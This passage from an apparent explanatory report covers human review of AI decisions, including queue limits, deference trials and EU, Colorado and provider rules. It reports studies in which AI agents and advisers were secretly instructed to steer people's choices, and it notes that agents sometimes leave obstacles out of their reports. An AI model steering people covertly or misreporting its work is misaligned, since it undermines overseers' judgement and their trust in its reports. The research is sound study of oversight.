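A cutoff chosen on last year's cases may be wrong for this year's. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this with requests to an assistant, some of them outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers accepted under the old cutoff were right. Reweighting the old cases to match the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the assistant then answered only 45.5% of requests.

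Reweighting works when only the proportions have changed. It can't help when the right answer to the same request has changed, for example because the insurer has new rules on flood damage. People then have to label new cases. Such changes are also hard to notice. In the same study, monitoring caught only 11.3% of the small ones within 2,000 checks.

One sign is that the types of case, or the share handed over, differ from those in the test period. But the share can stay steady while errors increase, because a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this in models that classify satellite images. As cloud and blur made the images worse, leaving out the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence stopped improving accuracy, and it reduced accuracy for the most overconfident models. A more reliable sign is a rising error rate in the random checks,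 measured separately for each type of case.

### More referrals than reviewers can handle

A review queue stays under control only if the arriving work takes less time, on average, than the reviewers have. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that companies must count the extra work that failed AI outputs create. Suppose the insurer gets 1,000 claims a day and hands over 10% of them to three reviewers, who can each do 36 ten-minute reviews a day. Together they can review 108 claims a day, slightly more than the 100 they receive. If the share handed over rises to 15%, the backlog grows by 42 claims a day and reaches 840 after 20 working days, which is almost eight days' work.

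When claims are queuing for review, each one handed over delays those behind it, so the cost of a review is no longer a fixed $20. If the delay adds $60 to each review, the review cost R rises to $80 and the cutoff falls from 97% to 94%. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) derives the same pattern mathematically, showing that the model should take on more risk as the queue grows. But if the model becomes less reliable, it should hand over more claims, which lengthens the queue when reviewers are needed most. If case volume rises and reliability falls far enough, no cutoff can both meet the safety standard and keep the queue from growing without limit. The company then has to hire reviewers, accept fewer cases or stop using the model for some of them.

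The obvious sign that reviewers are overloaded is that the oldest waiting case gets older every week. Reviewers may also hide the overload by working faster, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes as an invisible collapse of review quality. The queue then looks normal, but the time spent on each review falls. If haste raises the reviewers' error rate from 2% to 10%, a claim on which the model is 90% confident is no longer worth a $20 review. The company therefore needs to measure its reviewers' error rate on both busy and quiet days.

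## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The rule for handing a case to a human reviewer uses a fixed error rate for the reviewer, such as 2%. That rate may not hold for a reviewer who has already read the model's answer, because the answer can change what they look for and how sure they feel.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial of how far professionals defer to an AI agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service or drop it, and was looking for a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

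The work involved four choices, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes before and after farms joined | Direct comparison with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Those that joined | All members |
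| Weight of each farm | Equal | By production |

Each choice could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial. They could therefore determine whether the service met the board's target.

For each choice an analyst made, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option. The analysts, who did not know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

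Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50%. Suppose the analysts simply followed the agent in a share f of the choices and would have chosen the same option anyway in the rest. Half of the rest would match the coin flip by luck, so

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86

which gives f = 0.72. On this reading, the coin flip settled nearly three-quarters of the choices.

Having an opinion gave analysts only limited protection from the agent's influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position.

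When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Reviewers' own accounts are therefore a poor measure of how much they relied on a model.

The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. A coin flip also set which recommendation the agent favoured. This moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the options assigned for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or drop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

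### Why following advice is not the same as missing an error

Both options were defensible, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none in an analyst's decision to follow the agent. The agent may even have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. However, 新智元 notes that the comparison group was only 11 people who had chosen to work without AI. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

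The analysts gave up the choice itself. A board that hires an analyst partly for their judgement about which farms should count may get the model's judgement instead. This matters more when many organisations use the same model. KIberblick reports that, with no assigned preference, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams that each deferred to it could reach the same conclusion and appear to confirm one another.

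The trial probably overstates how hard an ordinary agent tries to persuade, because this one was instructed to argue for a single side. It also covered only one task with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

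People also follow advice to choose clearly worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Some consulted AI advisers secretly instructed to promote an inferior option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. These advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three-quarters of the participants still called them helpful.

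### "I don't know" almost disappears

A reviewer who can't tell whether a model is right should say so, and someone else can then look into the case. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that was almost always wrong on these questions.

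| Without payment for accuracy | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" (second experiment) | 44% | 3% |
| Right answers (pooled experiments) | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Mean confidence, 0 to 100 (third experiment) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. So some of them must have accepted a wrong answer from the AI when they already had the right one or could have reached it.

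Three of the experiments also tested paying people for accuracy. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" earned nothing. The next table shows results from the fourth experiment, which reminded people of these rules at every question. The row for wrong answers is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
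| "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |

When money was at stake, people asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more right answers. But paid participants still lost an average of about six cents per question with the AI, compared with about half a cent without it.

Making people request the advice offered little protection. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, and "I don't know" answers were about as rare as when people had to ask for it.

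The researchers chose questions on which the model would fail, so these results don't measure the average effect of AI advice. Someone who copies every answer would score close to zero on these questions, but 95% on questions the model gets right 95% of the time. The experiments show what people do when the model is wrong, and a company has to combine that with how often its own model is wrong to estimate the overall effect. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually right. Their participants were also answering film trivia online for small sums, and professional reviewers may take more care.

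### Counting one piece of evidence twice

A reviewer can make the wrong decision even when the model's advice is sound. Suppose half of an insurer's suspicious claims are fraudulent, and customers report fraudulent claims late three times as often as honest ones. A late report then raises the odds of fraud from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% chance. The reviewer phones the garage, which confirms the damage. If garages confirm the damage four times as often for honest claims as for fraudulent ones, the odds of fraud fall to 3:4, a 43% chance, and the reviewer should pay.

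Now suppose the model outputs a 75% chance of fraud based only on the same late report. A reviewer who treats this as a second, independent opinion multiplies the odds by three again, to 9:4. That is a 69% chance, so the reviewer wrongly concludes that the claim is probably fraudulent.

In late November 2026, Nour ITS (2026), in *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse*, reported on MIT research into this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when it makes a stronger model harmful. For a choice between two equally likely answers, a person who trusts the model fully but ignores the overlap has

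accuracy = Φ( (H + M) ÷ √(2 × (H + M + 2λM)) )

Here H and M are the strength of the person's and the model's evidence, λ is the share of the model's evidence that the person already has, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

Suppose a reviewer has 12 equally useful clues and is right 84.1% of the time when working alone (H = 2). The model has some of those clues and no others, so λ is 1.

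| Clues the model has | Model alone | Reviewer with model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 61% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 72% | 82.7% |
| 12 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Improving the model so that it uses four clues instead of one makes the joint decision worse, because the reviewer gives those four clues double weight and the other eight single weight. When the model uses all 12, every clue gets double weight, so their relative weights are right again and the harm disappears.

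The harm is also small. For any values in this formula, the reviewer loses at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. But the loss can be larger if the reviewer trusts the model too much. In the example, giving the model twice its proper weight could lower accuracy to 80.7%.

Kong and colleagues analysed ChatBench, in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 points. People gave the models only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and GPT-4o alone did better than people using it. The data do not show a stronger model lowering accuracy. At that level of trust, it could do so only if more than about 86% of its evidence overlapped with the person's. There was little overlap in the data, so they are weak evidence of how well people allow for it.

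Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and also double-counted the evidence that they and the AI had both used. They did worse when the AI was uncertain.

### When a person and a model do better together

A human reviewer improves a model's decisions only if the two together do better than the model alone. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a 2024 review of more than 100 experiments found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of those experiments, on spotting fake reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%, according to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*.

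The arithmetic explains why this is common. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Then

final accuracy = a + c(1 − a) − d × a

The reviewer helps only if c ÷ d is greater than a ÷ (1 − a).

| Model's accuracy | Reviewer helps only if c is more than |
|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 times d |
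| 90% | 9 times d |
| 95% | 19 times d |
| 99% | 99 times d |

If a model is 95% accurate, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors but changes 4% of its right answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy to 94.2%. As a model improves, reviewers have to be more selective about when they overrule it.

Most recent positive results show that people do better with a model than without one, which is easier than improving on the model alone. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Microsoft in which security analysts used the company's agent to judge reported emails. Their verdicts were 77% more accurate than a control group's. The agent prioritised the queue and explained its verdicts, and both features helped. But the control group worked without the agent, so the trial doesn't show that the analysts improved on the agent's own verdicts. ChatBench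 is another example. Its pairing of people with the weaker Llama model came closest to beating both people alone and the model alone, but was on the borderline between doing so and losing to the model alone.

Theory gives a clearer idea of when a person and a model together should beat either alone. Kong and colleagues prove that a person who weighs all the evidence correctly does at least as well as the model or their own unaided judgment, and better than both unless the model's evidence already includes everything the person knows. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that using the model's advice is easiest to justify when its errors are unrelated to the person's or tend to be in the opposite direction. If both make the same errors, the model has to be considerably better than the person before its advice is worth using. A good reviewer therefore knows things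 the model does not, makes different mistakes and can tell which of the two is more reliable in a given case.

Expertise helps reviewers somewhat. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) observed 20 professionals doing the same data-science assessment with an agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they completed less of the assessment.

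Expertise does not reliably protect people from being swayed. IT之家 reports that in the analysts trial, neither experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence. The Transmitter describes an older study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

### Designing the review

Reviewers can record a verdict before the software shows them the model's answer. KIberblick similarly advises people to write down which way they lean before they ask an agent. Reviewers can still change their minds, but the company can see every change and ask for a reason. The company also gets separate error rates for the reviewer and the model on the same cases. If judging every case twice takes too long, reviewers can do it for a random sample.

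According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that when there is no single right answer, the agent can instead make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first.

**Reviewers need separate evidence.** A reviewer who reads only the model's summary can check little more than whether it is consistent. The insurer's reviewer should see the original file and be able to phone the garage. The screen should also list the evidence behind the model's answer, so the reviewer knows that "75% likely to be fraud" is based on the claim being reported late and doesn't count the lateness twice.

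Buying a stronger model won't necessarily reduce the overlap between the model's clues and the reviewer's. Kong and colleagues show that if a stronger model simply draws more clues at random from the same pool, the share the reviewer already has stays the same on average. To reduce the overlap, the company has to choose a model or data source that supplies what its reviewers lack.

Planting known errors can test whether reviewers are catching mistakes, which their confidence won't show. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who got no explanation rated their confidence at 5.86 out of 7 when the AI's advice was right and 5.70 when it was wrong. Explanations of the AI's verdict or its uncertainty had no effect on overall confidence.

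A direct test is to slip recommendations known to be wrong into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 66% to 90%. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers miss one error in five, wrong decisions would get through in 1% of all cases.

The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, since an absurd mistake is easy to catch even without careful review. They should also be rare. A reviewer who handles 150 cases a week from a model with a 2% error rate sees about three real errors, and adding 30 planted ones would make that reviewer unusually alert. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, and software must stop the planted decisions from taking effect.

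When several options are reasonable, a company can't test reviewers by planting an error. It can instead copy the analysts trial, randomly varying which option the agent recommends and counting how often the final choice matches the recommendation. It should use practice cases so that the random recommendations don't affect customers.

Agents can produce far more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. A company should time careful reviews and use those times to set each reviewer's daily limit, because overloaded reviewers may hurry, as described earlier.

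Reviewers' targets also matter. The experts in Iqbal's study checked more and finished less, so rewarding reviewers for the number of cases they close discourages checking. Paying for accuracy helped modestly in the film experiments, and employers can measure accuracy by planting errors.

The overrule rate alone can mislead, so it is worth tracking both how often reviewers overrule the model and whether they are right. Suppose two reviewers each see the same 1,000 cases from a model that is wrong in 50. If one overrules the 50 wrong decisions and the other overrules 50 correct ones, both have an overrule rate of 5%, but the second has caught none of the errors.

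| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases overruled | 60 | 60 |
| Model's errors corrected | 40 | 15 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones | 20 | 45 |
| Final accuracy | 97% | 92% |

Two reviewers can each overrule 6% of the decisions of a model that is right 95% of the time, and one can raise the accuracy while the other lowers it. An overrule rate close to zero is just as ambiguous, because the model may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the cases. To tell the difference, a second person has to recheck a random sample of both overruled and approved cases without seeing the earlier verdicts.

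If the rechecks show that reviewers lower accuracy even with separate evidence and enough time, the company should stop having them approve every case, unless the law requires that approval. They would do more good checking random samples of the model's decisions and deciding the cases where they are more accurate than the model.

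## Decisions that law, providers or principle reserve for people

Some decisions have to go to a person even when the model is more accurate alone. Laws and AI providers' terms require human review of many decisions about credit, jobs, insurance and health, and a low error rate does not usually exempt a company from this requirement.

### Blame, appeals and choices of value

Someone has to answer for a bad decision. The New Mexico court could fine the lawyer who filed testimony that ChatGPT had made up, but not ChatGPT, which has no money or licence to lose. That doesn't mean a person must decide every case, since a bank can compensate people for wrongful refusals whether a clerk or a computer made them. A clerk who signs refusals without time to read them takes the blame for a process that managers designed, so the person who answers for the decisions also needs the power to change how the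 company makes them.

People affected by a decision often know things that aren't in the file. A loan applicant whose income fell last year may have been on parental leave. To contest a refusal, the applicant needs to know the reason and reach someone who can reverse it. But a right of appeal can't replace checks made beforehand. If a model wrongly refuses 50 loans, one in ten of those applicants appeals, and every appeal succeeds, the bank corrects only five of the 50 errors.

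Other choices belong to the people they affect. A model might predict very accurately whether a patient would prefer a longer life or fewer side effects, but the patient could still object if the hospital acted on the prediction without asking. Consent is harder to apply when people's interests conflict. Every patient in a crowded emergency department is affected by how many unnecessary visits the hospital accepts to avoid one missed emergency. A hospital board or health ministry can set that ratio in public, and a model can then apply it. Consent is therefore a stronger reason for people to choose the rule than for people to apply it to each case.

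### When the person is worse, or late

People also make mistakes and treat others unfairly. Suppose a bank's model gets 2% of 10,000 applications wrong and its loan officers get 6% wrong. Leaving the decisions to the officers causes 400 more errors, and anyone who defends doing so has to explain what justifies them. A model is also easier to test for unequal treatment, because testers can submit the same application under different names without the first submission affecting the second decision.

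A model may misjudge the same people every time. An applicant whom one loan officer misjudges can try another bank, but this helps less if every bank uses the same model.

Sometimes, if a model doesn't decide, people get a late decision or none. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 applications waiting and its staff can decide 50 a day, so the last applicant waits 20 working days. If a model grants the 800 that clearly qualify and staff decide the rest, the last applicant waits four working days, and the model refuses no one. The office will pay some people by mistake, and demanding the money back can cause hardship.

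### "Solely automated" decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as a refusal of credit. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, including explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract. A company that relies on either of these exceptions must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

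According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the word "solely" in Article 22 had long caused concern because a company might have an employee pass on the computer's answer and call it a human decision.

On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a German bank refused a woman a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit reference agency, according to TLT's *SCHUFA case*. The court also held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, so companies must obey it even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The agency must now comply as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual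 decisions*.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that member states dropped this change from a draft compromise.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, reject its output and stop it. Awareness alone probably won't prevent over-reliance, because reviewers can approve output too readily without noticing.

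These duties do not apply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on a new timetable in May. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

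### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on high-risk AI, but the state replaced that law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

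Colorado's AI law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The law can apply even when a person makes the decision, whereas Article 22 applies only when no person plays a real part.

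Colorado's new law covers more decisions than Article 22 but doesn't ban them. It focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains. The 2024 law would also have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the new one drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

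### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of their customers

A company that uses a commercial model must also follow the provider's terms, which can be stricter than the local law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets conditions for recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, including law, medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it or gives it to the individual as advice. That person needs the training or experience to judge it, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change it. The company must tell the individual that it used AI. An earlier version of the policy, described in Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, applied such requirements only when the output went to consumers.

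Where the law allows it, Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A reduced payment still needs review. In the earlier example, an insurer let its model approve claims above 97% confidence and refuse them above 94%. If the model is Claude, the insurer can use the 97% cutoff for claims it pays in full, but a qualified person must review every refusal, whatever the confidence.

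In criminal justice, Anthropic prohibits customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to arrest, charge, sentence or release, even if a person reviews the output.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, forbids customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include credit, employment, housing, insurance, law, medicine and migration. OpenAI's reason is close to the argument from consent: "People should be able to make decisions about their lives and their communities." Under a separate rule, any tool that gives people tailored advice that requires a licence must appropriately involve a licensed professional.

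OpenAI's policy has no general exception for favourable decisions, although the company can approve exceptions for particular partners. The policy also doesn't define human review, so a customer could claim that a quick glance is enough. Anthropic's definition rules that out, but a provider often can't tell whether anyone read the file, because it sees the requests sent to its model but not what the reviewer does with the answers.

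### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should be open about how confident it is. On long tasks, it should avoid needless waiting, for instance by making reversible choices. It should take special care before destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then.

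OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* summarises the Spec's 2025 position that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. For example, they sometimes guess on factual tests or, when working as agents, leave obstacles out of their reports. The documents also can't replace rules about who decides. A model may have no uncertainty to express about refusing a loan, but the bank may still need a person to review the refusal.

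### Military decisions

Providers also restrict military use. OpenAI says in its principles for national security partnerships that it will not support decisions over the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". Anthropic's standard policy bans using its models for weapons targeting, though the company may agree on different terms with government customers.

On November 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders had met in Shenzhen the day before. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

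Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start unless a human was involved. That wording would leave out smaller strikes, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to approving one that a model picked.

China's account doesn't mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The countries had published a list of agreements after an earlier summit in September. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the list included a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI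 incidents, but no commitment on military decisions made with AI.

There is a written precedent for nuclear weapons. After President Joe Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House said in a statement that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them, Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The wider promise of 2026 has no agreed text, so neither country can easily show that the other has broken it.

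### A loan refusal signed by a clerk

Suppose a bank uses Claude to read loan applications and draft refusal letters, which a clerk signs. Whether this satisfies the rules depends on what happens before the clerk signs.

| How the bank reaches the refusal | Solely automated under Article 22? | Human review under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| A loan officer decides, then the model writes the letter | No | Not required |
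| The model recommends refusal, then a loan officer works through the file and can overrule it | Probably not | Required and done |
| The model recommends refusal, then a clerk signs without reading the file | Probably | Required but missing |
| The model compares the applicant's income with a fixed minimum, and software sends the refusal | Yes | Not required |

All four applicants could get the same letter. The clerk's signature probably doesn't take the decision outside Article 22, because token human involvement doesn't count under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a score from another company, so it doesn't directly settle the case for a bank's own system. But its test is how strongly the lender relies on the output, and a clerk who signs everything relies on it completely.

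If the decision is solely automated, the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Even then, it usually has to let the applicant reach a person who can reconsider the refusal. The AI Act's oversight duties will apply to such credit assessments from December 2027.

The fixed income rule shows that a bank can't rely on just one set of requirements. Anthropic doesn't require human review in that case because the model exercises no judgement about the individual, but Article 22 applies to simple software as well as to AI. With an OpenAI model, the bank would probably need human review too, because it would still be automating a credit decision.

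A bank in Colorado will probably come under the new state law even if a loan officer carefully reviews each file, because the model's recommendation can still materially influence the outcome. A bank that uses Claude would also have to tell the applicant about the AI, even if the review is careful.

The bank can calculate whether its staff have enough time to review each refusal. If one clerk signs 160 refusals in an eight-hour day, each gets three minutes at most. If reviewing a file takes 15 minutes, the bank needs five people to review all 160. Under Anthropic's policy, those five must also know enough about lending to spot a bad refusal and have the authority to approve the loan instead.
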